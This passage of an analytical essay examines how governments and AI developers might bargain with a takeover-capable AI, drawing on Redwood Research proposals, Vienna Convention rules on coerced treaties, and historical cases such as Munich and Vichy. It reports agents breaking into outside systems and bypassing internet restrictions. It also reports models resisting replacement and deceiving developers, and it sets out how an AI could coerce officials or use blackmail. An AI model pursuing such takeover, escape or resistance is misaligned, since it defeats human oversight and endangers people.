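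Respondents would also need to understand the quantities. If about as many people accepted 0.05% as accepted 50%, the survey would be measuring their general feelings about AI, and the median reservation point would mean very little. Before the full survey, the pollster could check for this and for whether describing the offer as a loss changed the answers. The full survey should cover several countries and use random samples of the population, given what Pauketat and colleagues found on Prolific.

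A good estimate of what people would accept could help a government that had only hours to answer an AI and couldn't hold a vote, but it could also help the AI. In the running example, the AI would concede up to 14.5%, but if it read that most people would settle for 1%, it would have little reason to offer more. A government might try to keep the results secret, though an AI capable of takeover could probably find them. Respondents who saw this danger would have a reason to say they would refuse offers they would actually accept.

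## How governments and AI developers would decide

An AI would be bargaining with governments and companies, each with its own minimum share of future resources that it would accept. Several of them could also start a war without consulting the rest. Humanity therefore has no single minimum, even though a survey could estimate the smallest share that half the world would accept. The terms humanity would accept depend on whose agreement a settlement needs.

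### Deals that need approval at home

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) compares international negotiation to a game played on two boards. A leader bargains with foreign governments on one board and, on the other, with the parliament, ministries, interest groups and voters who have to approve the result. Putnam calls the agreements they would approve the "win-set". The domestic groups can only accept or reject an agreement, because any change would reopen the foreign negotiation.

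An agreement may need the approval of people who never vote on it. Putnam counts a government's agreement with the International Monetary Fund as rejected if labour unions in the indebted country refuse to cooperate with the austerity programme. A settlement with an AI would similarly depend on the people who command missiles and run power stations and chip factories. A president could accept the terms in good faith, but a general could refuse to carry them out.

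Leaders may agree to a deal that others on their own side then block. Putnam calls this "involuntary defection", to distinguish it from deliberate cheating. It almost happened in Japan in August 1945, when officers tried to stop the surrender that the emperor had ordered. An AI that feared involuntary defection might demand that humans disarm before it gave them anything.

Opposition at home can also strengthen a negotiator. During the Panama Canal talks, the American Secretary of State warned the Panamanians several times that 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. In the running example, an AI that could make the final offer would leave humans about 4.5% of future resources. If it knew that humans would ratify nothing below 10%, it would do better to offer 10% than to fight. But if they would ratify nothing below 15%, the two sides would go to war, because the AI would concede at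 most 14.5%. Before the Falklands War, Britain and Argentina reached several tentative agreements, but one government or the other rejected each of them for domestic reasons.

Outside pressure can change which policy a divided government adopts. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany, Japan and the United States each accepted an economic policy that a minority in its own government already wanted but had been unable to push through. Putnam thinks that neither the foreign pressure nor the domestic support would have been enough alone. An ultimatum from an AI might similarly help officials who already favoured settling to get their way. Putnam also cites Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found that in half of the crises they studied, top decision-makers were divided. An AI that could identify wavering officials could design its terms to win them over.

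The AI might also have trouble keeping its side of the deal. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* raises the problem that a deal with one running copy of a model may not bind the other copies. If the opponent were a coalition of AI systems, humans would need to know whether the system making the offer could commit the others to it.

### Three powers and one war

In a hypothetical case, three powers would split humanity's share equally. The first would settle if humanity kept at least 2% of future resources, the second would want at least 5%, and the third at least 20%. If any of them could start a war that drew in the other two, the AI would have to leave humanity at least 20% to get peace, even though the first two powers would accept much less.

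| Rule for accepting | Least human share that satisfies it | Would the AI concede it in the running example? |
|---|---|---|
| One power can sign for everyone | 2% | Yes |
| Two powers must agree, and the third obeys | 5% | Yes |
| Any power can start the war, and they share equally | 20% | No |
| Any power can start the war, and they share unequally | 9% | Yes |

The last row assumes that each power cares only about its own part. A third of 20% is about 6.7%, so the third power needs that much for itself. The first needs about 0.7% and the second about 1.7%, which brings the total to 9%.

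Like the two camps that valued galaxies differently, the powers would have a reason to exaggerate their needs. If the second power claimed to need as much as the third, the total would rise to 14%, which the AI would barely concede. If the first power also made that claim, the total would be 20%, leading to a war that all three would rather avoid.

The most demanding of the three powers sets the terms only if its war with the AI would draw in the other two. If the AI could tell attackers from bystanders, the other two might settle separately, and the third would have to fight with worse odds. The two might also restrain the third by force. Neither approach would be likely to work if the third power could attack data centres around the world before anyone stopped it.

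The three powers might have the same values and disagree only about their odds of winning, in which case the most optimistic government would decide for everyone. If they valued resources linearly and expected war to destroy 10% of them, minimums of 2%, 5% and 20% would mean that they put the chance of winning at about 2%, 6% and 22%.

### Leaders who expect to win

Goldstein's prediction that people will overrate their chances matters most for those in charge. He expects some of them to assume that AI systems can only be docile servants, which in effect means putting their own chance of victory at 100%. In the running example, they would value war at 90% of future resources and reject any offer below that. They might not even see the AI as something they could negotiate with.

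Better information might not correct these misjudgments quickly. Goldstein points out that nobody knows how to convert an AI's score on a test into its chance of winning a war. Some familiar weapons, such as chemical and biological agents, might also have no effect on a machine. This uncertainty would make bluffs harder to detect.

Overconfidence is more dangerous when many governments can start the war. Suppose each government has a one-in-five chance of overrating its odds of winning so much that it refuses even the AI's largest concession. If these mistakes are independent, the chance that no government makes one is 51% with three governments and 13% with nine, the number of states that now have nuclear weapons. Governments that share intelligence would tend to be right or wrong together, so 13% would be too low, but the risk would still grow with the number of governments that can fight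 alone.

### What researchers have proposed to developers

AI companies might hear an offer before any government did, since they run the systems and can inspect or shut them down. The most detailed proposals for bargaining with AI are written for these companies and mostly concern systems too weak to make an ultimatum.

Redwood Research limits its proposal to systems with no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such a system expects a more capable successor to replace it soon, and that successor may not share its goals. It could therefore gain by accepting payment to reveal that it is misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research or report security flaws. People would make most of the payment only once they had better tools for checking whether the system had kept its word.

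Redwood Research thinks a powerful AI that always wanted more resources would ignore such an offer and try to take over. Humans might have to promise it a substantial part of the future to change its mind, and even more because it would doubt their word. But Redwood Research thinks humans might be able to make a deal with an AI that would soon have enough resources to be satisfied, even if it had a substantial chance of taking over.

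Redwood Research also discusses the most that humans should pay an early AI system. That limit depends mainly on how much the system could reduce the danger from later ones, and on whether humans could buy the same help from another AI. Because the limit applies to payment for a service, it is of little use in deciding what humans should surrender to an AI that could take the resources by force.

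Lukas Finnveden, an analyst at Redwood Research, has made a rough estimate of what an ambitious promise might achieve. He imagines that the leading AI company pledges 10% of its equity to pay AI systems that cooperate. His calculation has five steps:

- The pledge has a 15% chance of persuading a given misaligned AI to cooperate.
- He halves this, mainly because there may be several such systems and one of them might have cooperated anyway.
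- Cooperation lowers the risk of an AI takeover by about 17 percentage points, through help with safety work and through evidence that could convince people of the danger.
- He multiplies by 20% for the chance that AI systems are misaligned and hide it.
- He multiplies by 55% because people might discover the misalignment without a deal, which would make the pledge less useful.

On these numbers, the pledge would reduce the risk of takeover by about 0.14 percentage points, which is less than a hundredth of the roughly 20% total risk Finnveden estimates. He warns against taking the numbers at face value but thinks they justify further work.

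Finnveden also considers a much larger offer, in which humans sincerely promise half of all future resources to a united group of AI systems that value resources linearly. There might be only a 50% chance that humans would follow through, and the AIs might halve the offer's value again because they could not fully trust the evidence. The promise would then be worth 12.5% of future resources to them, enough to deter a takeover attempt with a 10% chance of success. Humans would give up a quarter of future resources on average to prevent that attempt. Finnveden says he is hesitant about such an offer, and that its appeal depends on a person's values and on how useful the resources would be.

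Because of the same discounts, this approach cannot dissuade a much stronger AI from war. If the AI counts only a quarter of what humans promise, a promise of all resources is worth only 25% of them to it. The AI in the running example expects 85.5% from war, so humans would have to promise it more than three times the resources that exist.

Those discounts apply when humans hold the resources and the AI has to wait for payment. A takeover-capable AI could take its share at once, and humans would have to wait to see whether it left them theirs. Finnveden's figures therefore can't be used to predict how large a share such an AI would demand. They do suggest that even people willing to bargain with an AI may be reluctant to give it half.

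Developers could make their promises to AIs more believable before they need to make an offer. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* proposes that companies choose a string of text and commit to telling the truth whenever they show it to a model. An AI that had seen the company keep this commitment for years would have some reason to believe a later offer. But companies often deceive models in safety tests, so they would have to keep the honest conversations clearly separate from those tests.

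### What companies have promised their models

AI companies have promised their models far less than these proposals would offer. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) contains some of the most concrete promises. The company will keep the weights, the numbers that define a trained model, of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. It will also interview each model before retiring it and record any preferences about future models, though it does not commit to acting on them.

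In a trial of the interviews, Claude Sonnet 3.6 asked Anthropic to standardise the process and to give more support to users who had become attached to a model. Anthropic developed a standard procedure and published a page of advice for those users. It went further for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that paying users can still talk to the model and that it has a place to publish essays. Staff review the essays and can veto them. Anthropic has not promised the same treatment to other models.

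In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz praised Anthropic's decision to keep the weights and said it went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies. But none of these promises gives a model property or any claim on future resources. Even preservation might mean little to an AI with goals in the outside world, because it can't pursue them while in storage.

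Researchers have paid a model on a small scale. Greenblatt and Kyle Fish, who works on model welfare at Anthropic, tested whether Claude 3 Opus would stop deceiving its developers if it could openly object to a task. In some versions, they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Transformer reports that the model took the deal more than 75% of the time and that the researchers made the donation. But offering money had no more effect than letting the model take its objection to Fish. The experiment is better evidence that researchers will keep a small promise than that payment changes a model's behaviour.

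Anthropic's reasons for its commitments include safety and the possible welfare of its models. In tests, some Claude models had misbehaved when they faced replacement and had no other way to object, and Anthropic hoped that retiring models more gently would make this less likely. So a developer has already changed its policy partly to give its models less reason to resist, although it could still switch them off at the time.

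### What governments and companies did in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company responded by pausing some training of its latest models for two weeks and delaying its largest planned training run until 28 August.

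Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations during tests. The company announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other tool-use training of its most capable models until it was confident that it had additional safeguards. By the end of the month, it had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

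These decisions suggest that developers will accept real losses to keep control of their systems, even in a race. They don't show what developers would do after losing control. A pause delays a developer by some weeks and might lose it its lead, while refusing a takeover-capable AI could lead to billions of deaths. Competition also limits how much companies will sacrifice. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that in February Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

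The incidents might make leaders less likely to dismiss AI systems as docile, the mistake Goldstein expects. They could also have the opposite effect, because companies contained the agents each time and a leader could conclude that people always will.

Governments have concentrated on oversight. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. On 4 October, Trump put Jay Clayton in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Trump has said that the United States will not slow AI down.

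The United States and China have also begun to discuss AI. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that on 25 September Washington announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The channel could be useful if an AI made separate offers to the two governments, because each could ask the other what it had been offered. But the channel does not let either government block the other's decision to fight the AI or settle with it.

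All of these measures are meant to keep AI under human control or to limit the damage when it escapes. No government or leading developer appears to have published a policy on what it would concede if control failed. Transformer describes bargaining with AI as still far outside what most people consider reasonable, and such bargaining proposals usually involve paying a weak system to behave.

Governments have reasons not to disclose the minimum they would accept. Publishing it would help the AI, just as survey results would, and a politician who discussed surrender terms would seem to be admitting defeat. In 1958, after reports that researchers at the RAND Corporation had studied surrender, the US Congress barred federal spending on studies of when or how the country should surrender to a foreign power. Governments might have made private plans for an AI's ultimatum, but if they have not,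 leaders would have to settle their minimum, their allies' minimums and how to approve a deal after the AI had already set a deadline.

### A settlement in fiction

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, contains one of the few detailed descriptions of a government making such a deal. In the more hopeful of its two endings, American developers slow down and build an AI that shares their goals, while China's most powerful AI is misaligned. When the two countries negotiate a treaty, the Chinese AI secretly betrays its government to the American side in return for resources in deep space.

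The misaligned AI in that ending is the weaker party, and people keep most of the future. Its bargain is closer to the deals Redwood Research proposes than to an ultimatum. In the other ending, both countries' AI systems are misaligned and bargain with each other. The two governments believe they have secured peace, but the AI that carries out the bargain later kills nearly everyone.

The scenario is not evidence that either bargain would happen, though its writers meant it to be plausible. In both endings, at least one government approves a treaty without knowing what the AI systems have agreed. Domestic ratification, Putnam's second board, would offer no protection in that case, because the people voting would not have seen the treaty's real terms.

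## What law says about agreements made under threat

If a government accepted an AI's terms, both the government and the AI would want to know whether later governments could get out of them. International law lets a state disown a treaty that another state forced on it by threatening war. A promise to an AI would be even less binding, because an AI has no recognised standing to make a treaty.

### The rules on coerced treaties

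The main rules are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, but Article 1 limits it to treaties between states. The nearest human parallel to an agreement with an AI may be a government's deal with rebels. In 1999, Sierra Leone's government promised rebels an amnesty. In 2004, a UN-backed court ruled that the deal was not a treaty and that the amnesty did not prevent the court from trying people for international crimes.

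The Convention could still apply if an AI worked through a government it controlled, or made several governments sign a treaty among themselves to carry out the AI's terms. Three of the Convention's articles could make such a treaty void (FCDO, 1980).

- **Article 51** covers coercion of the person who signs. Consent obtained by threatening a state's representative has no legal effect.
- **Article 52** covers coercion of the state. A treaty is void if someone procured it by threatening or using force in violation of the principles of the UN Charter.
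- **Article 53** covers the content of the treaty. A treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule that states may not set aside even by agreement. The bans on genocide and slavery are standard examples.

The *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties*, completed by the UN's International Law Commission in 1966, explain the first two rules. They count threats against a representative's family as coercion, and also threats to ruin his career by exposing a private indiscretion. An AI that had read a president's messages could easily make the second kind of threat.

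Some members of the Commission wanted Article 52 to cover economic pressure, such as threats to strangle a country's economy. The Commission refused to list it and left the exact limits to later practice. A treaty that an AI obtained by threatening to crash the banks might therefore be harder to challenge than one it obtained by threatening war. Article 53 would void a treaty that gave people to an AI as forced labour, even if every government signed willingly, but it probably wouldn't stop governments from giving up empty galaxies.

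Articles 51 and 52 do not specify who has to make the threat, so their wording could cover a threat from an AI. A lawyer could object that the Charter's ban on force is addressed to states, so an AI cannot violate it. No court has had to decide the question.

An AI might also lie about its strength or bribe the negotiators, and the Convention treats those cases differently.

| | Threats (Articles 51 and 52) | Fraud or bribery by another negotiating state (Articles 49 and 50) |
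|---|---|---|
| Effect | The consent or treaty has no legal force | The injured state may choose to challenge its consent |
| Can the state keep some clauses and reject others? | No | Sometimes |
| Can later acceptance remove the right to object? | No | Yes |

Humans could not use Article 52 to cancel the loss of the galaxies while holding the AI to its guarantee of the Earth, because the article would void the whole treaty and they could not keep only some clauses. If they wanted to keep the treaty once the threat had passed, the Commission thought they would in effect have to make a new one, this time as equals.

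### Munich and the night in Berlin

On 29 September 1938, Germany, Italy, Britain and France met in Munich and agreed that Czechoslovakia must give Germany the Sudetenland, its mainly German-speaking borderlands. Czechoslovakia was absent from the conference, as Macmillan's *Prague in Danger* recounts. Its government accepted the terms the next day because the alternative was to fight Germany without allies. Hitler had said publicly that he would make no more territorial demands in Europe.

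Less than six months later, Hitler summoned the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, to Berlin. *Record of a meeting between Hitler and Czech president Hacha*, the minutes taken by the German diplomat Walther Hewel, covers their conversation from 1.15 a.m. on 15 March 1939. Hitler said his army would invade at six that morning. He said he would crush the Czechs if they fought, and give them autonomy and some national freedom if they let his troops in.

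Hácha replied that resistance would be foolish, and asked how, with only four hours' notice, he could keep an entire nation from resisting. He thought that in 50 years people might see his decision as fortunate. According to the Nuremberg tribunal's judgment, reproduced on the history website PHDN, Hermann Göring also threatened to destroy Prague from the air. Hewel did not record that threat in his minutes, which a Nuremberg prosecutor warned the court came from a biased source.

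Hácha signed the *Agreement between Hitler and Dr. Hacha* at 4.30 a.m. It contains no hint of a threat. It records that he "confidently placed the fate of the Czech people" in Hitler's hands. In it, Hitler promised them the autonomous development of their national life, but the German occupation lasted six years.

The International Law Commission used Hácha's treatment as its example of a coerced representative, though it acknowledged that the Germans had threatened his country as well as him. The legal status of the Munich Agreement took longer to settle. Britain announced in 1942 that it no longer considered itself bound because, in its view, Germany's conduct had destroyed the agreement. The Free French declared the agreement void from the beginning.

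West Germany and Czechoslovakia recognised in a 1973 treaty, reproduced in CVCE's *The Treaty of Prague* (1973), that the Nazi regime had imposed the Munich Agreement under threat of force, and deemed it void "with regard to their mutual relations". But they did not undo all its effects. People kept the nationality that either country's law had given them, most legal effects on individuals from 1938 to 1945 remained, and Czechoslovakia could not use the treaty to claim compensation. If people repudiated a settlement with an AI after several generations, they would have to make similar exceptions for everyone who had built a life under it.

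### France's vote of full powers

The French case involved a parliament rather than a frightened president. Germany defeated France in June 1940 and occupied more than half the country under an armistice. On 10 July, the two chambers of parliament met together in Vichy and voted 569 to 80 to let Marshal Philippe Pétain's government write a new constitution.

Germany had not demanded this vote. Pierre Laval, Pétain's deputy, persuaded and pressured the members, arguing that a defeated France had to adapt to the new Europe. German troops were about 50 kilometres away. Some opponents had sailed for North Africa, and parliament had already expelled most of its Communists. The next day, Pétain made himself head of state and adjourned parliament. The law required the nation to ratify any constitution he drafted, but he never put one to a vote.

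Charles de Gaulle, who had continued the war from London, denied that the regime was lawful. His legal adviser René Cassin argued that parliament had no power to delegate the writing of a constitution, a point much like Locke's about legislatures. He also relied on an 1884 amendment that protected the republican form of government, and on the pressure under which the members had voted.

In August 1944, de Gaulle's provisional government issued an ordinance declaring that the Republic had never legally ceased to exist. Vichy's laws were void only once the authorities had expressly said so in each case, and many ordinary laws survived. The state also could not use the ordinance to avoid compensating Vichy's victims. In 2002, France's highest administrative court ruled that the state had to pay half of the damages that Maurice Papon, an official who helped deport Jews, owed their families.

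Pétain's powers were later repudiated even though a majority of seven to one had approved them. An AI that obtained a lopsided vote in a parliament, or even in a world referendum, could expect later generations to make Cassin's arguments against it.

### Korea and the word "already"

In November 1905, the Japanese statesman Itō Hirobumi went to the Korean palace with soldiers and pressed the emperor's ministers to accept a treaty that gave Japan control of Korea's foreign relations. On 22 August 1910, Korea's prime minister signed a second treaty, which annexed the country to Japan. Japan ruled Korea until 1945.

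These treaties are harder to challenge than Hácha's agreement because they are older. Before the League of Nations, lawyers generally accepted that a state could impose a treaty by threatening war. The International Law Commission held that the modern rule does not invalidate treaties that were lawful when they were made. Threats against the individuals who signed have been grounds for invalidating a treaty for much longer. Korean arguments have therefore focused on how the ministers were treated in 1905, and on missing authorisations and ratifications.

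USIP's *Resolution of Korean Forced Labor Claims Must Put Victims at the Center* reports that the International Law Commission endorsed the case against the 1905 treaty in 1963. This seems too strong. In his report to the Commission that year, special rapporteur Humphrey Waldock included the treaty in a list of "alleged instances" taken from a Harvard study. When the Commission explained the final rule in 1966, it gave only Hácha as an example.

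When Japan and South Korea established relations in 1965, they could not agree on whether the old treaties between them had ever been valid, so they chose wording that each could interpret in its own way. Article II of their 1965 treaty confirms that all treaties between the two empires up to the date of the annexation "are already null and void" (The World and Japan Database, 1965). Hosaka (2017), in *Article 2 of the Korea-Japan Basic Treaty*, explains that for Japan, "already" implies that the treaties were once valid, while Korea maintains that they never were.

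The ambiguity still has consequences. In 2018, South Korea's Supreme Court ordered a Japanese steel company to compensate men it had used as forced labourers, partly because the court considered Japan's colonial rule illegal. South Korea's foreign ministry repeated in August 2024 that the annexation was "fundamentally null and void", according to Daum's *Foreign Ministry reconfirms illegality of Japan's 1910 annexation of Korea*.

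Czechoslovakia, France and Korea recovered their freedom because other countries defeated the power that had coerced them. The legal arguments affected only what happened afterwards, including who owed compensation and which laws remained in force.

### Limits in national and company law

Many governments could not lawfully accept an AI's terms on their own. Ukraine's constitution requires a national referendum to change the country's territory, and Russia added a constitutional ban on giving up territory in 2020. France's constitution requires the consent of the affected population. It also forbids constitutional amendments while the integrity of the country's territory is under attack, a rule that grew out of France's experience in 1940.

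These rules protect land on Earth. They might apply if an AI demanded sovereignty over a region full of chip factories, but a promise about distant galaxies would not change any country's borders.

A state that breaks its own rules on making treaties might still be bound by the treaty. Under Article 46 of the Vienna Convention, a state can invoke a breach of its own law about who may make treaties only if the breach was manifest and the rule was of fundamental importance. The International Law Commission found several cases in which a state had called a treaty unconstitutional, but none in which the other party had accepted the claim. Its members did not want every government to have to study every other government's constitution. An AI could read all of them in minutes, so it would have trouble claiming that it didn't know a referendum was required.

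In any case, under Article 34 a treaty creates no obligations for non-party states without their consent, so a deal accepted by the United States could not bind India or Brazil.

An AI company could not give away most future resources, because a buyer gets no better title than the seller had and no company owns other galaxies. It might hand over its data centres, its money and perhaps the weights of its models. Its directors could also challenge a contract signed under threat. In *Barton v Armstrong* (1973), a company's former chairman had threatened to have its managing director murdered if he did not agree to buy the chairman out. The Privy Council in London, on appeal from Australia, refused to enforce the deal against the managing director, even though he also had business reasons to sign.

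### Galaxies that no state owns

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 creates a more basic problem, because governments have agreed that none of them can own outer space, which is what the AI would be asking for. Under Article II, outer space is "not subject to national appropriation" by claim of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means.

A government therefore has no title to a galaxy that it could transfer. It could only promise to stay away and not interfere with the AI's use of the galaxy. Giving the human share of 40 million galaxies to the United States, or dividing it among all countries as sovereign territory, would conflict with Article II as much as giving those galaxies to the AI. Humans would need a new institution to hold their share, or a new treaty.

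States disagree about how far the ban extends. The United States and Luxembourg allow companies to own minerals they extract in space because they consider taking resources from an asteroid different from claiming the asteroid itself. An AI could make the same argument, but the distinction would mean little once it had used all the matter in a galaxy.

The treaty also makes governments responsible for the space activities of private bodies under their jurisdiction and requires them to supervise those activities. If an American company's AI launched probes without permission, other states could hold the United States responsible. The United States could leave the treaty, but withdrawal takes a year, which might be far longer than the AI's deadline.

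### Who may answer

Astronomers have spent decades on the related question of who should reply if they detect a signal from another civilisation. The International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, dated 1 June 2026, replaces a 2010 version. Under Principle 7, researchers should take part in international consultations, through the United Nations and other broadly representative bodies, on whether to reply and what to say, and "no reply should be sent" until those consultations have produced a result.

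The researchers who revised the declaration argued about how strict this clause should be. Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2025) report in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* that their 2024 draft had stronger wording than the 2010 version, that an August 2025 draft offered softer alternatives, and that the ban on replying was in the text by September. They invited more than 350 people to comment on the August draft and received 30 responses.

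The declaration is voluntary, has no signatories and applies to researchers, so a president could ignore it. It leaves the procedure for consultations to a separate agreement, and it doesn't cover messages sent before anyone has detected a signal. But it settles in advance that the people who receive a message have no special right to answer it. AI companies might be the first to hear an AI's offer, and governments could apply the same rule to them.

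Under the declaration, discoverers should also have other organisations check the evidence with different instruments before announcing a detection. Governments could likewise ask independent experts to test an AI's claims about its strength before anyone discusses terms.

Waiting is much easier with aliens than with an AI. A civilisation 100 light years away would expect no answer for at least two centuries, so a few years of meetings would make little difference. An AI could set a deadline of one day and treat silence as refusal. A ban on replying without consultation would then amount to a decision to fight, unless governments had already agreed on a faster procedure.

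### Promises the law will not enforce

The legal rules that protect people from coerced bargains also make their promises less valuable, as Locke's rule on extorted promises does. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1960 that a company benefits from others being able to sue it, because otherwise nobody would rely on its contracts.

The running example shows how far the AI's offer could fall. Suppose there is a chance r that humans will one day repudiate the settlement, regain power and take everything back. An AI that expects 85.5% from war will accept a human share s only if

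(1 − r)(1 − s) ≥ 0.855.

| Chance that humans later take everything back | Largest share the AI concedes |
|---|---|
| 0% | 14.5% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 10% | 5% |
| 14.5% | Nothing |

Risk-neutral humans lose nothing by this, because a 5% share plus a one-in-ten chance of recovering everything is also worth 14.5%. But people who mainly want a secure, modest future would lose about two-thirds of the share they could have had, in exchange for a gamble they care little about. If the chance of recovering everything were above 14.5%, the AI would rather fight.

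International law voids a treaty obtained by force only if the force was unlawful, so the peace treaty that the Allies imposed on Italy after the Second World War is valid. Waldock warned that if every treaty signed under force were void, armistices and peace settlements would be insecure and wars harder to end. Governments could make a similar exception for AI by agreeing beforehand to honour certain settlements with one, but that would tell every AI that threats can produce binding promises.

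The strongest reason to doubt that the law on coerced agreements matters here is that a dominant AI would rely on its power. Gerald Fitzmaurice, Waldock's predecessor as special rapporteur, made this argument about states. He thought that a state able to force another into a treaty would also force it to comply, and that many of the treaty's effects would be irreversible by the time anyone could repudiate it. Waldock answered that the United Nations gave a coerced state some prospect of using its rights later. That answer fails if the AI is stronger than all the members of the United Nations combined, and no court could recall probes already travelling at nearly the speed of light.

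Fitzmaurice's argument applies less well to the first days of a settlement. Hitler had thousands of soldiers ready to march, but he still kept the elderly Hácha up until 4.30 in the morning to get his signature. Hácha's order to offer no resistance then kept nearly all of the Czech army in its barracks. An AI that needed generals to stand down and engineers to hand over an off-switch would similarly benefit from an acceptance that people regarded as lawful. If the generals and engineers thought their president had no right to sign, some might refuse, as de Gaulle did. Once the AI had the off-switch and could run the power stations itself, it would no longer need their obedience.
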